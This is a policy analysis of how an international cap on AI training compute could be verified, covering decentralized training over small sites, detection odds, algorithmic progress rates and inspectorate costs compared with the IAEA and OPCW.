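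Engineers had begun to build such systems by 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes the company's pilot, which records network traffic on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs some of the work to check it. A startup called Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its results should be more informative than a developer's own tests. Amodo's paper gives no results from either project, and both are tiny compared with a site of 100,000 chips.

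Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, since they need no new technology. But they are less useful against small breaches, as in the search for undeclared clusters. An owner would have trouble diverting 38,600 chips without the site's staff noticing, but might be able to divert 386. The methods closest to being ready are therefore much more useful for a cap of 10^26 than for one of 10^24.

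Scher and colleagues accept that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until better tools exist, they expect that inspectors will have to be on site continuously or the chips will have to be off. If a treaty with a cap of 10^24 took effect now, owners would probably have to either run many of their chips on slow connections with inspectors in the building or shut them off.

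## Training spread over many small sites

Since 2023, researchers have developed methods for training a model across machines connected by ordinary internet links. These methods weaken the bandwidth limits that inspectors might impose on declared data centres, because such limits prevent machines from training a model together only if training needs fast connections. They also let someone split a forbidden run among several clusters, each small enough to escape registration. Splitting is a much bigger problem under a low cap, because a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only a few such clusters, while a run of 10^26 would need hundreds or thousands.

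### How training can do without fast links

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips training a model together normally exchange updates several times a second. Over the internet, these exchanges would be far too slow for a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, trained over connections with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. One exchange would take about eight days, and the run's 235,000 exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

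In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others, then sends only the change in its parameters. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and start the next round from the result. Exchanging changes every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts traffic 500-fold and reduces performance only slightly.

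Later versions reduce the traffic further. Sites can send only the largest changes, rounded to very few bits, and add whatever they left out to the next exchange. They can also send one part of the model while they continue training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which sites trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each exchange more than 146-fold, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than sites exchanging full corrections at every step.

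The main cost is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the drift gets worse with more sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that pattern, it estimates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site to produce an equally good model. Both figures fit a simple rule:

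extra compute factor = (number of sites)^0.195

Under DiLoCo, each site also needs enough memory for the whole model. Developers can avoid this by giving each site only some of the model's layers, but the sites then have to pass intermediate results to one another at every step.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) points out that large companies can also use such methods to train one model across several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run of this kind that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Inspectors could find each of those sites by its power use, so a network of small sites is the harder problem for a treaty.

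### The largest runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Total compute | Sites | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 | About 84% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | – | – |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 70 contributors in all | 94.5% |

All three runs passed 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's monitored band begins. The two larger ones also passed 10^23, but none reached 10^24. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its number of contributors comes from 0G Labs (2026), a competitor. The batch sizes that Lidin and colleagues report imply that no more than about 25 of them contributed to a typical exchange.

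The last column leaves out any loss of quality from drift, which is harder to measure. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, while Meta's Llama-2-70B, trained in a data centre on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on several other tests. The comparison shows that internet training can produce a respectable model, but it doesn't show how much compute was wasted, because the two models were trained on different data. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve.

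The record for the largest such training run is disputed. 0G Labs says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over connections of one gigabit a second. That would be the largest by parameters, but total compute also depends on how long the training lasted. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model across thousands of mixed chips, including gaming cards.

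Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically feasible. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the available ways to save bandwidth, and adding others could have allowed roughly 250 times as much compute, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Getting enough chips is harder. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's, which has some $30 billion of equipment, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Open projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI doubts they will catch up with the leading companies this decade.

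However, these projects would threaten a treaty once they reached the cap, even if they were still far behind the leading companies. They need only double their record to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but a cap of 10^27 is a thousand times higher. A well-funded cheat could also buy chips instead of waiting for volunteers. INTELLECT-1's 14 sites had eight H100s each, half of what MIRI's draft allows outside inspected facilities. Those 112 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about six months, given the optimistic speed assumed earlier and Epoch AI's rule for the loss.

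### How many sites a breach would need

Suppose a treaty keeps its limit on unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents whatever the training-compute cap. One site of that size performs about 10^24 FLOP in two years, so a run of 10^25 FLOP over the same period would take ten sites if spreading it out lost no efficiency, and 18 if the loss grows as Epoch AI suggests.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study for MIRI, uses a more detailed simulation. It assumes sites within the same limit, home-grade connections of 100 megabits a second and runs of up to 740 days.

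| Forbidden run | Sites for two years, no loss | Sites for two years, Epoch AI's loss | Sites for six months, Epoch AI's loss | Sites in Rahman's simulation | Hardware cost in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 | 18 | 98 | 34 | $31 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 | About 300 | About 1,700 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 | About 5,300 | About 30,000 | – | – |

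At 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, Rahman's figures are about twice Epoch AI's because the simulation assumes slightly slower chips and larger losses of compute. In the simulation, 80% of the compute is useful with two sites and 37% with 34 sites.

The two estimates of the number of sites needed for 10^26 operations differ by a factor of more than 15. The arithmetic that reproduces Rahman's figures for smaller networks implies that 4,706 sites could perform nearly 4 × 10^27 operations in two years, about 40 times what they deliver in the simulation. Losses in training quality account for a factor of 2.5 in that gap. Most of the rest is presumably time spent waiting for data, since this network splits each copy of the model between two sites. Faster connections or better methods might therefore greatly reduce the number of sites needed. But even 300 sites is a large secret operation, and 4,706 sites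 would hold 75,000 H100s.

The model from such a run would also be worse than its compute suggests, because limited memory forces the developer to train a small model for too long. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 FLOP network would produce a model no better than one trained in a data centre with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model from the two-site network would be almost as good as its compute suggests.

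This depends on keeping the cluster limit at 16 H100-equivalents. Under the two-year rule, a treaty with a cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow unmonitored clusters of 1,600. Six of those could reach 10^26 FLOP in six months, just as six clusters of 16 could reach 10^24. Each of the larger clusters would need about 2.2 megawatts, so they would be easier to find, but inspectors could no longer rely on discovering a large network of sites. To force a cheat to run hundreds of sites, a treaty with a high cap would also have to keep the cluster limit low, and inspectors would then face the same tens of thousands of small clusters as under a cap of 10^24.

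### Repairing the cluster definition

The MIRI draft already forbade training across several sites, because its definition of a cluster included any chips networked to work together. But it was difficult to prove that chips at separate sites were working together. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), someone could gather thousands of chips in small groups, and if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

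The definition's bandwidth test does not help either. Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 25 gigabits a second, well above home connections, because they considered home connections too slow for practical training. In Rahman's simulation, though, a network can exceed 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits a second at each site, about 1/600 of the threshold. Average upload speeds are 57 megabits a second in the United States and 47 in China, so no bandwidth test could distinguish such a site from an ordinary household.

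Bandwidth limits inside declared data centres have a similar weakness. Rahman estimates that cutting each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits a second raises the number of sites needed for 10^25 FLOP from 34 to 3,082. That would strongly deter someone hiding sites around a country, but the owner of a data centre with 100,000 H100s could divide it into 6,250 groups of 16 and still complete the run in two years over links that slow. Inspectors would need to set the limit lower still, or also check what the chips are running.

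MIRI fixed its definition by adding a memory limit. Some chips have much more memory relative to their speed than an H100. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips, for instance, are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much. A site with more memory can train a larger model without splitting it. Under the revised definition, a cluster must register if it is faster than 16 H100s or has more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory.

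MIRI announced the change on 9 April 2026 and said it would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. The full study followed on 28 May, according to Rahman's publication page. In that study, a model of equal quality still requires five times as many sites, but the extra cost is only about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The limit reduces the largest model that fits on one site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

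The benefit of the memory clause also depends on the cap and the connection speed. In Rahman's results, the cheapest network for 10^24 FLOP has two sites with 16 H100s each, exactly at the new limit, so the clause does not stop it. At 10^25 FLOP, the clause rules out the cheapest network if connections run at 100 megabits a second. At one gigabit a second, the cheapest network already complies. It needs only 16 sites, costs $12.9 million and would produce a model nearly as good as the 34-site network's. The clause therefore makes large, high-quality runs over slow connections harder, but it does not help enforce the draft's own cap of 10^24 FLOP.

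All these figures are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main losses to experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many sites. The simulator originally assumed that sites could compress their exchanges 16-fold without much harm. Covenant-72B's training achieved 146-fold compression, and Rahman raised the assumption to 150-fold. Other assumptions favour the cheat, such as an unlimited supply of good training data, when enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP would be hard to find. The counts for two or 34 sites need much less extrapolation than the one for 4,706.

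### What the memory clause brings into scope

| Chip | Most chips allowed by speed alone | Most chips allowed with the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 20 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 40 | 40 |
| RTX 3090 gaming card, from 2020 | About 110 | 53 |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | About 32 | 13 |
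| DGX Spark desktop machine | About 128 | 10 |

The clause mainly affects owners of older data-centre chips. A university with three eight-chip A100 servers would have to register them, although together they are only about half as fast as 16 H100s. Rahman calls the added burden minimal, partly because a single such server has only 640 GB. But Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would need to register, which does not match the limit of 1,280 GB. Nobody has counted the clusters between those two figures, and there may be many.

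The last four rows depend on what counts as "accelerator memory", which the revised definition limits. The term would naturally include the ordinary graphics memory on gaming cards, but Rahman recommends counting only high-bandwidth memory and says that computer farms for rendering films would remain exempt. If all accelerator memory counts, two servers with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards each or a classroom with 11 DGX Sparks would need to register, provided the treaty body regards those machines as AI chips. If only high-bandwidth memory counts, owners of such machines would stay exempt and could assemble far more memory than 16 H100s have. Negotiators would need to settle which memory counts before anyone could compile a register.

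### Detecting a small network

MIRI concludes that a secret network is very unlikely to stay hidden, but it assumes tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Its argument is convincing for the largest runs but not for a run split across two sites, which one or two people could look after.

Suppose each site has a 1% chance of exposure during the run, through an employee, a neighbour or a supplier, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one site comes to light is:

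chance of exposure = 1 − 0.99^(number of sites)

If each site independently has a 1% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one is detected is 2% with two sites, 29% with 34, and 95% with 300. The 1% is illustrative, but for any small risk per site, a network of two sites is almost as likely to escape detection as a single hidden cluster.

Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, because a foreign programme can't easily reach or protect state employees. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that the US Senate has passed, would reward people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes a similar scheme for unauthorised training.

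Chip accounting works best against large networks, as it does against large clusters. The simulated 10^26 network uses 75,000 H100s, about 0.4% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, while the two-site network needs only 32. Financial investigators would also find the small network harder to detect, since its $1.6 million in purchases would fit within an ordinary equipment budget, while the large network's $3.8 billion would attract attention.

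Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, could do more damage to a network than to a single cluster. Evidence at one site may lead to the others, and under DiLoCo each site has a full copy of the model. Some recent methods let a run continue after losing several sites, so Rahman advises inspecting all suspected sites at the same time. As with any small site, inspectors would first need a lead. Internet traffic is unlikely to provide one, because it is usually encrypted and its volume is no larger than a household's.

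Even after finding a site, inspectors would have to show that it was training a model. Researchers at MIRI have built software that recognises training from a chip's memory and power use, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). This software could help if inspectors had access to the running chips.

The time that training takes gives inspectors some advantage. The two-site network would need about 19 months to reach 10^24 FLOP, while the six-site network could finish in six months but would have three times as many sites to hide. Rahman's preferred technical remedy is a register of chips whose location can be verified, which would work as well against two sites as against thousands. A related proposal would let chips exchange data at high speed only within approved groups. Rahman thinks this would also block DiLoCo, but DiLoCo needs so little bandwidth that the restriction would have to cover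 slow connections too. Neither feature exists on current hardware, and many chips already in use cannot receive them through an update.

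## How the burden changes over time

The figures so far describe hardware and training methods at roughly their 2025 level, but both keep improving. If a treaty sets the cap at a fixed number of operations, the burden grows only because chips become cheaper and more numerous. If the treaty aims to keep AI below some level of ability, the cap also has to fall whenever better methods let developers reach that level with less compute.

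### A fixed cap

Chips get cheaper fairly slowly. Computing speed per dollar rises about 1.3-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI data that Barnett (2025) uses in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP, which now costs about a million dollars, would still cost about $100,000 in nine years.

Gaming cards have improved at a similar pace. By the MIRI draft's measure, Nvidia's RTX 5090 of 2025 is 2.75 times as fast as its RTX 3090 of 2020, a gain of 20% to 30% a year. If gains of 30% a year continue, a top gaming card will match one H100 between about 2028 and 2031, and 16 of them around 2040. Data-centre hardware reaches a fixed limit much sooner. Nvidia's GB200 chips are each about as fast as 2.5 H100s, so one server with eight chips of that speed exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, whereas exceeding that limit with H100s would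 take three servers.

The stock of chips grows faster than their speed per dollar. On the recent sales trend, the computing power in use would increase about 2.6-fold during 2026. If the largest site also grew 2.5-fold, the Pareto distribution used earlier would give between 41,000 and 130,000 sites above 16 H100-equivalents, about twice as many as a year earlier. Until a treaty sends every new chip to a declared site, each year of delay could double the number of small clusters to find. After that, growth in the stock of chips would no longer make the search harder.

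The work of checking declared sites would keep growing after the treaty began. A stock of chips 2.6 times as large would need 2.6 times as many random checks, unless the chips kept automatic records.

### A cap that follows better methods

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper for MIRI, explains why algorithmic progress would force a treaty body to lower two numbers. Developers who needed less compute to train a dangerous model would also need fewer chips, so the unmonitored-cluster limit would have to fall with the cap. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents:

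limit after t years = 16 ÷ g^t

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, the limit reaches a single H100 after log 16 ÷ log g years. That is about two and a half years if g is 3, a year and a half if g is 6, and eight months if g is 60.

Starting with a looser cap only delays the increase in burden. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the two-year rule gives a limit of 1,600 H100-equivalents. That limit would fall to 16 in about four years at a threefold yearly gain, or in just over one year at a sixtyfold yearly gain.

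Some of the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability would happen before the treaty took effect. When MIRI proposed its limits, it expected an agreement to take effect one to two years later. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model as good as one that had needed 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of the proposal.

### Why the estimates differ

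The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It treats better methods as if they enlarged the model and its training data, then uses models' prediction errors to estimate how fast this "effective" size grew. It measures only pre-training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the figure was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

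Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a sixfold gain. They used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and related each model's position to its training compute:

ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

In this model, k measures how much ability extra compute adds, and b measures how good the methods are. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. This estimate is uncertain mainly because k could be measured on only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama. Using k from one generation gives a factor of 4 and using k from another gives 20, while the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no gain) to 50.

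The sixtyfold figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several scores on a standard index of tests, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. The median gain across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was 57-fold.

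The gains at individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher replied in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* that leaving out the two models the critic most distrusted lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. Scher's best guess is about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. The critic forecast about 13-fold for the following year, so the two disagreed more about the method than about the rate.

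Catch-up is fast partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher includes them. Scher's method also favors newer models, because their developers may have trained them for the kinds of task in the index and because they often reason at length before answering. That reasoning uses extra compute each time the model runs, which isn't included in a count of training compute.

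The right measure for a treaty depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. The catch-up rate applies to small groups that want to copy the abilities of today's largest models, because they can train their own models on the larger models' outputs (distillation). MIRI mainly wants to stop anyone from building something far more capable than any existing model, and distillation is less helpful for doing that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that distillation reduces the resources needed to reproduce an existing ability but doesn't raise the highest ability a developer can reach.

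Epoch AI's article reviews all these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The lowest recent figure, 1.57-fold a year, comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models, using at most 10^19 FLOP each, with the published methods and datasets of each period from 2019 to 2025.

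| Yearly gain | Source | Cap falls from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP | Limit falls from 16 H100s to one | One top gaming card exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han | 5.1 years | 6.1 years | 5 to 6 years |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.1 years | 2.5 years | 2.7 to 3.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.8 to 2.1 years |
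| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 year | 1.2 years | 1.4 to 1.7 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months | 1 year | 1.2 to 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 8 months | 10 to 12 months |

The last column assumes that gaming cards also become 1.3 times as fast each year. Better methods matter far more than better cards, except at the lowest rate.

### Whether progress would continue under a cap

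All these estimates describe years in which developers could train ever larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured progress depended on that growth. A nearly threefold yearly gain from 2012 to 2023 compounds to a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but they could account for less than a 100-fold saving on small models.

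Most of the rest that could be explained came from two changes that save more compute as runs get larger. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Extrapolated to the larger runs of 2023, the total saving is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

Changes like these save more compute as runs grow, so under a fixed cap developers would get the benefit only once. Developers would also find it harder to discover new ones, which may look unimpressive in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. But their experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI warns that the researchers extrapolate the results across five orders of magnitude.

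Barnett's 2025 study is less reassuring. It lists 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the research that introduced each one. About half needed no more than eight H100s, or no more total compute than it took to train OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019. A quarter needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations.

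These findings are compatible because inventing a method can take far less compute than benefiting from it. The researchers who introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a single machine with eight chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^22 FLOP, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed several hundredfold.

A strict cap might also slow invention. The compute used to develop new improvements, excluding those that needed almost none, has grown about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. The effect could come later, because Barnett adds up all the models trained for each piece of research, while a cap applies to each run. Researchers with less compute would also use it more carefully. But the published papers leave out failed experiments, so the true totals are higher.

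Better data could keep progress going with little compute. Patel and Han found that, over the six years they studied, improvements in data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while improvements in models reduced it only 3.7-fold. Developers can test ways of filtering data on small models. However, the supply of web text is finite, and careful filtering may help large models less.

Progress under a cap would therefore probably be slower than the headline rates, but nobody has measured that progress at the scale where a cap would apply. Even if progress were only 1.57-fold a year, a limit of 16 chips would fall to one chip in about six years, and MIRI wants an agreement that could last for decades.

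### Restricting research instead

MIRI proposes slowing improvements in training methods so that the cap need not fall. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that undermines verification, such as work on better distributed training, but it aims not to restrict work on specialised AI. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady trend. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress at the threefold annual rate. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that no cap could prevent its use.

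Inspectors would then have to monitor people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. If 10,000 researchers each had two interviews a year and one interviewer could conduct 200 a year, this would take about 100 interviewers. Finding interviewers who understood the research well enough to notice a false answer would probably be harder than paying for them.

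The list of approved methods for monitored training runs would provide a second check, since an unlisted method in the code would be evidence of banned research. But this check would not detect new methods used only in runs below the monitored band.

The part of the burden that comes from better methods hardly depends on the level of the cap, because the same people could develop them whether the limit was 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. Barnett (2026) argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

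Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it because developers can make AI more capable through either compute or methods, so limiting only one leaves the other open. Without such restrictions, inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers, which they doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

A government could also abuse a system for tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that safeguards could limit the new powers. They add that superintelligence built by a private company might give unrivalled power to one to ten people. That comparison will persuade only those who think superintelligence is realistic.

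Verification may be the weakest part of the proposal. Half of the improvements on Barnett's list could have been developed on eight H100s, and the MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s outside inspected facilities. Much of the banned research could therefore be done on legal hardware, and inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on what people told them. Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and a government that kept inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified research too. Barnett replies that few people can advance the leading models, so other countries might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. His argument is less convincing for a small team of capable but little-known researchers.

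Interviews would also reveal much less if AI systems could do the research themselves. When MIRI set its limits, it thought this might happen within a couple of years. Barnett therefore wants restrictions in place before anyone trains such a model. Once one exists, inspectors would also have to control inference, which needs only a few chips. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so any improvement published before the ban would permanently lower the cap needed to hold AI at a given level.

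## Estimating the cost at each level

No treaty body inspects AI data centres yet, so any cost estimate has to be based on agencies that inspect other things. The IAEA checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both decide how closely to watch a site partly by how much material it handles, much as inspectors enforcing a compute cap would use the number of chips.

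### What nuclear inspection costs

| IAEA safeguards, 2023 | Total | Average per site |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 1,367 | – |
| Visits | 3,136 | 2.3 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | 10.5 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | 1 |
| Seals checked | 26,000 | 19 |
| Staff | 848 | 0.6 |
| Budget | €190 million | €139,000 |

The budget consists of €162 million in regular funds and €28 million in extra contributions. The number of sites is nearly twice the about 700 facilities that Scher and colleagues cite, presumably because it includes "locations outside facilities", the IAEA's term for places that hold only small amounts of nuclear material.

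On these figures, a visit lasts four and a half days and costs about €61,000. The IAEA has a core group of more than 275 inspectors and spends nearly €700,000 per inspector. That is far more than a salary because each inspector depends on about two other staff and on laboratories, satellite images and equipment. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts the equipment at 55,600 items, which cost more than €259 million.

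The IAEA's budget has not kept up with its work. In 2021 it had 873 safeguards staff, who spent 14,649 days in the field. Both figures were slightly lower in 2023, even though the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities had kept growing. The safeguards part of the regular budget for 2026 is about €172 million, according to the IAEA. The draft budget for 2027 is flat in cash terms, which the G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, describes as another cut of 3.8%. Members also pay late, and the EU complained that they still owed €124 million of their regular contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total. Members of a compute treaty could likewise weaken inspections by holding the budget flat or paying late, without openly opposing them.

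An inspectorate would also take time to build. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course, and only 11 completed it in the year to June 2025.

### Light rules for countries with little material

IAEA staff work out each country's possible routes to a bomb and how long each route would take. They class a route as near-term if it takes two years or less, and give the most attention to short routes and to the most sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. A compute treaty could likewise give the most attention to the sites that could reach the cap soonest.

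Countries with little or no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which simplifies their inspections. As of June 2025, 99 countries had one in operation. The original version, from 1974, suspends a country's duty to submit an initial report on all its material and the IAEA's right to carry out verification there, so the agency has to take the country's word that it has little to inspect. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but 13 countries still had the old version in 2025. The IAEA drew no conclusion about the 15 countries that had the old version in 2024.

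The MIRI draft's exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents avoids a lot of inspection, but someone still has to confirm that a cluster is as small as its owner claims. The IAEA's experience suggests that a treaty should keep the right to visit exempt owners, even if inspectors rarely use it, because countries may take decades to restore that right once it is given up.

### How chemical inspection thins out

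The Chemical Weapons Convention divides chemicals into tiers by how useful they are as weapons and how widely industry uses them. For most tiers, its Verification Annex sets one threshold at which a country must declare a plant and a higher one at which inspectors may visit it routinely.

| Tier | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents such as sarin | 100 grams a year, for research and medical uses | Any declared facility |
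| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited industrial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The rules deliberately limit inspections of the two lowest tiers. A country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of plants it has declared in those tiers, up to a total of 20. A country with 40 such plants can receive five inspections, while one with 1,000 can receive 20, or one for every 50 plants. The OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year worldwide before the pandemic, and 200 for each of 2024 and 2025. Most of these inspections are at plants in the bottom tier.

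Member governments do much of the remaining work. They must declare past and planned activities every year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). In March 2025, for example, the UK government submitted its report on 2024, and that August it submitted its 2026 plans for the most dangerous tier of chemicals. What governments spend on this work does not appear in the OPCW's budget.

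A compute treaty could copy the gap between the two thresholds, for instance by registering every cluster above 16 chips but routinely visiting only those above 160. That would be much cheaper. But visiting only one chemical plant in 50 is acceptable partly because a plant that makes 200 tonnes a year of an ordinary solvent is far from producing a weapon. By contrast, under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 160 chips could complete a forbidden run in less than three months.

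### Assumptions behind the estimate

The costs below are a new and rough estimate, which combines the two agencies' practices with the chip and site counts worked out earlier. It rests on these assumptions:

- The world has 16 million H100-equivalents in service, as at the end of 2025, spread over sites according to the Pareto distribution with a at 0.7 or 0.9. The two-year rule sets the largest unmonitored cluster at each cap.
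- Owners move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into shared facilities that hold 10,000 each. Larger clusters stay where they are.
- At a cap of 10^26, each facility needs between 0.2 inspectors, the IAEA average, and two residents, as at an American nuclear power plant. At 10^25 it needs two to five. At 10^24 and below it needs five to ten, because keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five people.
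- To look for undeclared clusters, inspectors also visit other premises each year, equal in number to 5% of the sites that were above the limit before any chips moved. The percentage comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- Each inspector can make 11 such visits a year, as at the IAEA, and costs $700,000 a year with all support. A euro counts as a dollar, since the difference is small beside the other uncertainties.
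- At 10^22, between one and ten million homes and offices have a gaming card fast enough to exceed the limit. This is a guess.

| Training-compute cap | Facilities after the move | Inspectors per facility | Search visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 820–880 | 0.2–2 | About 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300–1,500 | 2–5 | 210–350 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,300–1,800 | 5–10 | 1,050–2,800 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,400–1,900 | 5–10 | 5,300–22,000 |
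| 10^22 FLOP | 1,400–1,900 | 5–10 | 57,000–530,000 |

Below 10^25 the number of facilities hardly grows, while the number of search visits rises steeply.

### The inspectorate's cost at each cap

In the next table, the range for owners runs from one owner for every five sites to one per site. The row for 10^23 leaves out workstations and racks of gaming cards, so its figures are minimums.

| Training-compute cap | Owners above the limit | Sites above the limit, before the move | Share of AI chips at those sites | Inspectors | Yearly cost of the inspectorate |
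|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 160–880 | 820–880 | 59–83% | 170–1,800 | $0.1–1.2 billion |
| 10^25 FLOP | 840–7,000 | 4,200–7,000 | 75–92% | 2,600–7,500 | $1.8–5.3 billion |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4,200–56,000 | 21,000–56,000 | 88–97% | 6,600–18,000 | $4.6–13 billion |
| 10^23 FLOP | 21,000–440,000 | 105,000–440,000 | 98–100% | 7,500–21,000 | $5.2–15 billion |
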